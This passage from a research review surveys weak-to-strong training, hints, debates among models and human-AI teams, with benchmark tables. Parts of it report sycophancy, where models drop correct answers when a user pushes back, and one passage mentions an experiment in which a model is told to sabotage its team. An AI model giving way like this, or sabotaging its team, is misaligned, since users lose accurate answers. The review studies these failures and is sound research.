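| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 and 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 and 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 and 45.8 | 63.4 |

The best result was slightly higher than the 63.0 the student scored when trained on the original Tülu 3 data, which developers had made using much larger models and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

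The models' average scores hide some complementary knowledge. On a test of school-level arithmetic problems, Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 and Qwen 0.5B 39.2, both well below the student's 76.0, yet training on their responses raised the student's score to 79.8. A test of competition mathematics is a less clear case because Qwen 1.5B outscored the student before training, 41.6 to 31.2.

In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama's 8B model on pairs of responses from a mix of weaker models. Training it to imitate the better response in each pair lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer that response over the worse one raised its score to 64.5.

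A deliberately silly experiment shows what the model learns. Before training, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. The researchers then trained it on responses with only two or three sections:

| Training | Sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with three | 4.4 |
| Prefer three over two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two over three | 1.1 |
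| Prefer one response with three over another with three | 6.1 |

The third and fourth rows use the same responses with the preference reversed, so the direction of the difference caused the change. The model also had no signal for when to stop, and made almost every word a heading. The good valuer has the same problem, since going up by the full $10,000 between the poor valuers' figures would overshoot, and a valuer who had started at $105,000 should not have gone up at all.

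Geng and colleagues proved that the method usually works in a simple mathematical model, where each party sorts examples into two classes using a weighted sum of features. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a party's weights line up with the ideal ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the better and worse teachers. Training improves the student, if it stops in time, when

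$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 E > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. $E$ measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. With many features, two unrelated sets of errors hardly overlap, so $E$ is usually close to zero.

If $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, their accuracies are about 80%, 67% and 60%, and the useful signal is 0.072. For a student with 90% accuracy, the signal is only about 0.02. Two poor teachers can therefore improve a good student, but the useful signal shrinks as the student gets better. Assuming that the models' errors are unrelated may also be optimistic for real language models, given how similar their mistakes have become.

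The student's scores rose with the gap in quality between its two teachers, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairs of Qwen teachers much larger than the student made it worse. In one, it was trained to prefer a 72B model's responses over a 32B model's, and in the other, over a 14B model's. The researchers suspect that this training taught the student to avoid the rejected responses, which were better than its own.

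Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the difference at every word. The student, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, writes its own solution. The method builds each target by starting with the original student's scores for the possible next words, or parts of words, then adding a better small model's scores and subtracting a worse one's. Suppose the original student is split evenly between two words, the better small model gives the first word 60%, and the worse one gives it 40%. With the difference at full strength, the target gives that word 69%, more than any of the three models does.

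With two untuned Qwen models as sources, the student's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the sources themselves scored 14.9% and 1.7%. Nearly half of that gain came from one competition. On coding tests, the student improved by 1.2 points. In another experiment, the better source was a 4B model with extra training in mathematics, and the student reached 51.8%, compared with 46.5% when it imitated that model directly. However, the 4B model scored 48.8% on its own, so it was much stronger in mathematics than the student when training began.

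### Weak models as guides to where the mistakes are

Two other methods from 2026 take the correct answers from elsewhere and use a weak model only to make training more efficient. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of the model being trained as the weak model. Ordinary training on correct answers corrects a wrong option in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so wrong options with low probability get little correction. The earlier version still gives some of these options a substantial probability, so the method blends the two models' scores and trains the blend on the correct answer.

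For example, suppose the current model assigns a 1% probability to a tempting wrong answer and the earlier version assigns it 20%. An equal blend of the two assigns it about 5%. The current model receives half of the resulting correction, which is still more than twice what it would receive if trained alone. The method also selects training examples on which the model's confidence is low or has fallen.

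On three Qwen models, this method raised average mathematics scores by 2.9 to 5.9 points over ordinary training of the same length. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be luck. In tests on one of the models, blending accounted for more of the gain than the choice of examples. If the two versions are too similar, the blend is almost the same as the current model.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) train a student by trial and error, with an automatic checker that tests whether its final answers are right. They also work out the direction in which the same kind of training had changed a smaller model. Whenever the checker's feedback would change the student along that direction, forwards or backwards, they make that part of the change up to 50% larger. The smaller model can therefore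 only enlarge changes that the checker's feedback already produces.

They compared this with several other methods on three tasks, averaging scores over training, which favours methods that learn quickly. The student averaged 60.8% with their method, 49.2% with Yu and colleagues' method and 45.4% with the checker alone. On a set of logic puzzles, a teacher that solved only 29% helped a student reach about 88%. The student's changes followed the smaller model's direction less and less as training went on, so the teacher was most useful at the start. The teacher sped up learning, but the information about what was right came from the checker.

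### Could the student have improved without the supervisor?

A rise in the strong model's score doesn't prove that it learned anything from the weak model. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of seven language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or common sense, so these models must have known most of the answers already.

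A more extreme warning comes from an experiment in which a model improved even though its rewards carried no information about the correct answers. In trial-and-error training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with random ones. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised a 7B Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

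The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition. The review describes three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far each update can go, and this limit may reinforce habits that are already common. The Qwen model often reasons in a style like computer code, which happens to suit mathematics.
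- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%.
- Gains may depend on how strong the model is to begin with, since some researchers have also found them in models outside the Qwen family.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours a version of the second explanation, in which training makes the model recall stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) is closer to the first, arguing that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are and carry no useful information about which answers are right.

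*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the stored-answers explanation on newly generated calculation problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, while random or wrong rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. The model trained with correct rewards also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. This is some evidence that training produced a new ability, although the original model might have matched it with more attempts.

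*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without any feedback about correctness. In one experiment, the training problems were strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so even the wording of a prompt can bring out an ability that training then strengthens.

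These results don't apply directly to training on labels. A model that learns from random rewards still practises on its own attempts, some of which may be good, while a student that trains on enough random yes-or-no labels will learn to guess. But for any experiment in which a weak model seems to help a strong one, we still need to ask how much the student would have gained from the same amount of training with a useless source.

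Geng and colleagues' controls come closest to an answer. They trained Llama's 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, and its average score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preference, the score fell to 63.2. Preference tuning alone wasn't enough, and the training preferences had to favor the better responses. But the model could already write those responses, so this was still elicitation. The most direct sign of knowledge passing from the weaker model is the small part of Goel and colleagues' gain that came from questions only the supervisor got right, but that result still lacks the comparison with a second training run.

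If weak labels mostly bring out existing abilities, their value depends on what the student learned in pre-training. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were pre-trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well. A model would have no such examples for a task that no person can do well, and its ability might be much harder to bring out.

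## Experiments with language models that receive advice or work in teams

A weaker party can also influence a strong model through the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model sees a question, usually its own first answer, and then a hint, an objection or another model's answer. Researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the model's answer gets better or worse.

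### Hints from an adviser with the answer key

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models hints that should have been very easy to use. When a solver model got a problem wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a worked solution if one existed, and explained the solver's mistake. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the hint. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and hints. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

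The paper describes GPT-4.1 mini as the more capable adviser, but it is a small model, and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking could probably have outscored it on many of these problems. GPT-4.1 mini's advantage over such a solver was having access to the answer key, just as the night nurse's advantage over the consultant is having been in the room.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four tries and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with the score a solver would reach by acting on every sound hint. Even the best solvers scored 15–25% below that level on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both versions of Claude got nearly all the five-digit multiplication problems right, but no model scored above 20% when the researchers changed the rules of arithmetic to those of base 16.

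Hints raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it scored 96.5% with hints and about 86% without them. The 86% is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions have four options, and a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be certain to reach the right one by its fourth try. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw models repeatedly return to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

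To find out whether poor hints caused the failures, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude never solved. Human checkers agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. It attributed 63–72% of the failures on two tests of general knowledge to the solver rather than the hints, as well as 86–100% of those on GPQA and all of those on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

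Some of what the researchers call resistance may be inability. A solver can accept that its third step is wrong and still be unable to correct it, and it can't learn a missing fact from a hint that leaves out the answer.

They tested several explanations and found no support for them. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers didn't improve less. The subject's familiarity, judged by Wikipedia page views, and the number of steps a problem needed didn't matter either. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the solver's answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the reachable score.

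One explanation they didn't rule out is that the solver can see its own failed attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that send commands to software tools. After a command failed, the transcript contained the command and an error message, and every model became more likely to repeat the command exactly. On 19% of items, an exact copy was the models' most likely next step, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, regardless of the message that followed it.

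This explanation fits the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma changed its earlier answer less often when that answer was visible. But Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In a test where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer, and Gemma corrected the error 74.5% of the time.

Acting on feedback can go wrong in other ways. *Seq@K* (2026) found that some DeepSeek and Qwen models resubmitted the same failed program, and that revisions that addressed every complaint often broke something that had worked. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), more detailed criticism helped one model slightly and made another considerably worse.

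Models do much better when a fault is easy to fix once someone has pointed it out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted flaws in answers and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed 95.6% of the flaws with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. The stronger model made better use of the feedback but gained less from it, because it could find most of the flaws itself.

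### Giving way to a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a form of over-deference in which a language model agrees with a user's mistaken view on a question it would otherwise get right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from flattery and from agreeing with a user who is right, so they study only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion.

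*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model dropped 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seemed to treat the feedback as an instruction to change its answer, without checking whether the answer was wrong.

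To judge whether a challenge does more harm than good, researchers have to count both kinds of change. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, does this with a simple formula. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, drops a share $k$ of its right answers when challenged and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge therefore helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For the chemistry model this threshold is about 16–21%, so telling the model that it was wrong would help only if its answers were usually wrong.

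Lee tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply and gave a final answer. Lee varied the maximum length of the reply, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Model and test | Maximum reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
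| Qwen 4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen 4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen 8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen 8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen 4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen 4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

With room to reason, the models corrected far more mistakes and abandoned about as many right answers as before, or somewhat more. The user had supplied no information, so any improvement came from eliciting abilities the models already had. The challenge itself may have contributed little, because the models had to give their first answers without reasoning and might have improved just as much if the user had politely asked them to think it through.

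A model can concede a point in writing without changing its answer. OLMo, another model in Lee's study, opened 80% of its long replies on general knowledge with a concession such as "You're right", but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers.

Stronger models aren't necessarily better at standing by correct work when someone disputes it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems, along with a question in which a student insisted that the work was wrong. The models differed more in how often they confirmed the correct work than in how often they could solve the problems themselves.

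In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy is mostly part of a more general tendency to treat what the prompt contains as true. Many other researchers attribute it to training on human ratings, which rewards models for pleasing people. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each prompt attributed a tempting wrong answer to the user, to a neutral third party or to a source that sounded reliable, such as an expert or a lookup tool.

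The models followed reliable-sounding sources much more often than they followed users. They followed users somewhat more often than neutral third parties, so the user's role made some difference. But when the researchers told a model that only an independent grader would see its answer, it followed the user's mistaken claim about as often as before. This counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the person reading their answers.

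Shapira and colleagues then added an equal number of questions that the models had first got wrong, and had the user or source suggest the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable-sounding source's 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also turned down most of the good corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from a source that was wrong half the time. Neither model showed much sign of recognising which suggestions were right.

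Instructions that warned models about users' mistaken beliefs also made them less likely to accept corrections from other sources. In two smaller open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less often and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. Lee found the same trade-off when adjusting the internal activity of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the strongest adjustment, the model abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1%, but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%.

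### Both faults in one model

The same model can show both feedback friction, which researchers study on questions it keeps getting wrong, and sycophancy, which they study on questions it first gets right. With long replies, the smaller Qwen model in Lee's study dropped 13.6% of its right answers on general knowledge and kept 57% of its wrong ones. Both rates were lower on the school science questions, which were easier for it.

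Kumaran and colleagues' experiment gives a clearer standard for how easily a model should change its mind. A perfect reasoner who heard opposing advice would switch only if its confidence in its own answer was lower than the adviser's stated accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
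|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser no more accurate than a coin toss on two-option questions could still lead Gemma to change an answer it was 70% sure of. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

Showing Gemma its first answer made it more confident in that answer, but it remained oversensitive to opposing advice. Even after the researchers accounted for the added confidence, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had. Overconfidence and oversensitivity can partly cancel out, so a model may change its answer about as often as it should, but on the wrong questions.

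A model can drop a right answer even when it is highly confident in it. After a challenge that gave no reason, Lee's smaller Qwen model dropped 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

### What weaker models could add to a team

A stronger model can also work alongside weaker ones instead of receiving a single piece of advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams achieve strong synergy, meaning they do at least as well as their best member. Four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. Some teams learned which member was the expert and others didn't.

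On five standard tests, the researchers also calculated how often at least one member had the right answer. A team could reach this score by always picking the right member, so it shows how much the weaker models could have added. The expert could change from question to question, since a weaker model was sometimes right when the best one was wrong. These are the scores on 100 questions per test:

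| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert was | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

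The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% for teams that failed to match their expert even when they knew who it was, but the table doesn't support this. The 41.1% comes from HLE and compares the 28.0% scored by teams that didn't know who the expert was with the 47.5% in the last column. The equivalent shortfall on MMLU Pro is 6.3%. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests.

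The weaker models could therefore have added between 5 and 19 points to the best model's score. Some of that is luck, because if four models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time. Luck explains less on SimpleQA, where models have to supply the answer themselves, and teams that knew which member was the expert gained 8 of the 10 available points.

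Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams' main problem is using their experts, not identifying them, but the evidence from these tests is mixed. Naming the expert raised the team's score by 7 to 12 points on every test except MMLU Pro. On GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, this gain was larger than the remaining shortfall. However, the researchers used the correct answers to identify the expert on each question, which a real team can't do.

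Their conclusion fits two survival exercises better, in which teams ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One model in each team received expert information about all the items. On the moon exercise, the team's error was 79% larger than this model's when nobody identified the expert and 82% larger when the researchers did. On the sea exercise, it was 56% and 59% larger. These teams used smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

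One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that other members proposed compromises, such as moving an item part of the way up the list, instead of adopting the expert's ranking. Teams that compromised more had larger errors on the moon exercise and on a third task, about a student election. So did teams whose experts made concessions, which is over-deference on the expert's part.

Larger teams did worse relative to their expert, an effect the researchers call expertise dilution. Averaging also limited the damage from bad members. Performance barely fell when the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team.

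### Debates between unequal models

In a debate, models see each other's reasoning and can revise their answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed GPT-4o mini with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On general knowledge the three scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% alone. The researchers compared a majority vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate:

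| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Two GPTs, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT, two Llamas | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

The small losses in the team with two GPTs could be due to chance. The seven-point loss in the team with two Mistrals is harder to attribute to chance. But debate helped the team with two Llamas on two of the three tests. None of these mixed teams clearly beat GPT alone.

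Across the debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce how often they abandoned right answers.

Debate worked much better on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The models had to work out who was who, and debated one character at a time. Individual models solved 35% of the smallest puzzles before the debate and 77% after it. On the largest puzzles in that comparison, the share rose from 23% to 45%. The models also did a lot more reasoning during the debate, so some of the gain might have come from the extra reasoning rather than the exchange of answers.

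Wu and colleagues found that models that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they began in an incorrect majority, the stronger models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected themselves in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

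The puzzles may favour debate because a model can check an argument against what every character has said, without having to trust whoever made it. Most of the debaters that followed arguments a separate model rated as sound were right over 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. On a common-sense question, a model may have nothing to check an argument against except its own opinion.

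### Clues that only one model has

Researchers have also adapted the hidden-profile task for language models. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks that a single model can solve if it has all the facts. When a group fails, its members have therefore not shared or used the facts they had. *Consilience* (2026) notes that groups of models reproduce many of the failures seen in human groups.

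The student election in Pappu and colleagues' study was also a hidden-profile task. In one version, each model had private facts about a different candidate. The teams' error was 66% larger than the expert baseline when the models didn't know who had which facts, but only 17% larger when the researchers told them, and that gap could be due to chance. In another version, one model had all the private facts, and telling the team which one reduced the excess error only from 99% to 74%. It may be easier for a team to ask each member for a fact than to let one member overrule the others.

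### Teaching models when to listen

Language models often follow directions without knowing how good the directions are. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested 42 versions of language models on small maps. The models reached the target in 79% of attempts with helpful directions and 4% with misleading ones. The low figure doesn't by itself prove that the models defer too much, because following a stranger's directions can be sensible if the map is hidden. To measure help and harm separately, researchers also need to test the models without advice.

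In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models step-by-step plans for mathematics, programming, web searches and office software. Some plans were useful, and others were plausible but misleading. The models were Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2, all released in 2026. Good plans raised scores in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, while bad plans lowered them in all twelve. On mathematics, Gemini scored 76.7% alone, 83.3% with good plans and 33.3% with bad ones. Most of these tests seem to have had about 30 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemini's 43-point drop with bad plans is much larger.

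Models were also slow to notice when good advice turned bad. If a plan began well and then became misleading, they usually did worse than if it had stopped at that point.

The researchers then tried to train two smaller Qwen models to be more selective. First they showed a model misleading plans together with correct solutions, so that it learned to solve problems despite the plan. Then they used trial-and-error training, again with misleading plans, and rewarded only success at the task. The models saw good plans only in the final tests:

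| | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Mathematics, after first stage | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Mathematics, after both stages | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Online shopping, before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Online shopping, after first stage | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| Online shopping, after both stages | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

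On mathematics, the first stage made the model resist bad plans but also stopped it from benefiting from good ones. The model did not need to tell good plans from bad in that stage, because it could have earned a perfect score by ignoring every plan. The second stage restored the benefit from good plans but removed half of the added resistance to bad ones. The shopping results are more encouraging, because after training bad plans did almost no harm and good plans still helped a little, although much less than before.

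*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) steers a model's attention away from a user's pressure and towards the evidence in the prompt. The researchers count a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when a document supports another one. But they altered the documents to support false answers and left out questions the model had first got wrong. The test therefore measures whether a model follows the document it receives, not whether it accepts corrections that make it more accurate.

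Wang and colleagues also checked whether their training carried over to advice from other models. Four copies of the mathematics model worked on 30 competition problems, five times each. Before training, influencing one another led the copies to make two corrections and two new mistakes. After the first stage of training, it led to eleven corrections and one new mistake, but after both stages it led to only five corrections and three new mistakes. These counts are small, and because the copies were equally able, the experiment did not test learning from a weaker model.

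The training helped less with false information in a model's stored notes. The models could check the notes against an archive, and after training they did so more often when the notes were false. With false notes, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 14.4% after the first stage and was 13.3% after both stages. Without notes, the same trained models scored 28.9% and 25.6%.

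## Experiments that add human judgement to more accurate AI systems

A language model that receives a hint or an objection still writes the final answer itself. But when a person works with an AI system, the person usually makes the final decision, even on tasks that the system does better alone.

### When a person sees the AI's answer and decides

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

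The average hides a reversal:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People who were more accurate than the AI did better with its input than alone. When the AI was more accurate, the less accurate party was deciding how far to trust the better one, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. The loss of 0.54 is poor evidence that people have nothing to add to a more accurate system, because it could come entirely from people overruling the system at the wrong times.

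Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both. The last column is what a perfect chooser would score if the errors were independent:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

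People would also have scored 69% on the hotel reviews by following the AI on a random 78% of them and their own opinion on the rest, so the score is not evidence that they knew when the AI was wrong. On the birds, no random mixture could have beaten 81%, so people must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

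The average loss may also depend on when and how researchers ran the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. A later reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most experiments gave participants no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This is consistent with the finding that children learned more once they saw the balance beam tip, but it compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

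*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, which now cover 420 papers and hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, or 0.20 worse when outlying experiments were excluded.

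People gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were, which is unsurprising because anyone can improve by copying a better system. Combinations of people and AI did better relative to the stronger of the two when each handled different parts of the task. This finding is newer, since the 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, but it too rests on comparisons between studies. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review is slow, most of the models in those papers were probably well behind current ones.

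### Conversation and one-way advice

Some experiments find that people improve on a more accurate AI while making the final decision themselves. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, making them more accurate than GPT-4o alone. Even working with Llama raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone.

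The researchers then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. This time people gained only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. People with advice achieved 21–38% of the gain they could have had by always choosing the better answer.

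Conversation gives a person more to work with, because someone who doubts a step can ask the model to redo it and check whether the new version makes more sense. Part of the gain may therefore come from eliciting a better answer, and a second automatic prompt might work equally well. But people who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, even though they were no better at solving problems alone. Recognizing what the AI knows seems to be partly a separate skill from doing the task. Both models are now old, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current systems.

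### When a fixed rule does the weighing

Steyvers and colleagues had a statistical model, rather than a person, make the final decision. In their experiment, 145 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The people and the image-recognition networks classified the photographs without access to each other's answers. The statistical model used photographs with known labels to learn how reliable the people and the networks were, then combined their answers for new photographs.

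The researchers worked out when a person and a machine make a better pair than two people or two machines. Let $h$ and $m$ be the strength of the person's and the machine's signal, meaning how far the right label stands out from the noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If the noise is equally large for both, the best possible combination has a signal of

$$\sqrt{\frac{h^2 + m^2 - 2\rho hm}{1-\rho^2}}$$

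For two equally good members, this becomes $m\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. The mixed pair does better than two people or two machines if its signal is stronger than either pair's. This is more likely when the person and machine are similarly accurate and the correlation between them is low.

The formula also shows what a weaker person can add to the machine alone. The square of the pair's signal equals

$$m^2 + \frac{(h-\rho m)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

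An ideal rule therefore never does worse than the machine, and the person adds nothing when $h = \rho m$. This is the same point at which the best weight on a weaker estimate falls to zero. For a machine that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, these are the best scores a pair could reach:

| Person's accuracy | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 91.2% |
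| 70% | 91.7% | 90.1% |

Steyvers and colleagues used 0.33 as the correlation between a person and a network. At that correlation, a person with the junior analyst's 70% accuracy adds 0.1 percentage points to the score. A second machine as good as the first would raise the score to 91.7%, even if the correlation between the two machines were 0.71. A person would raise the score more than the second machine only if they were right more than about 82% of the time.

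Within those limits, fixed rules can work well. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule that adds up the team members' answers, weighting each by the member's confidence and past reliability. They tested it on the noisiest of the same photographs, where most of the networks beat people, and on a task in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of machines on both tasks.

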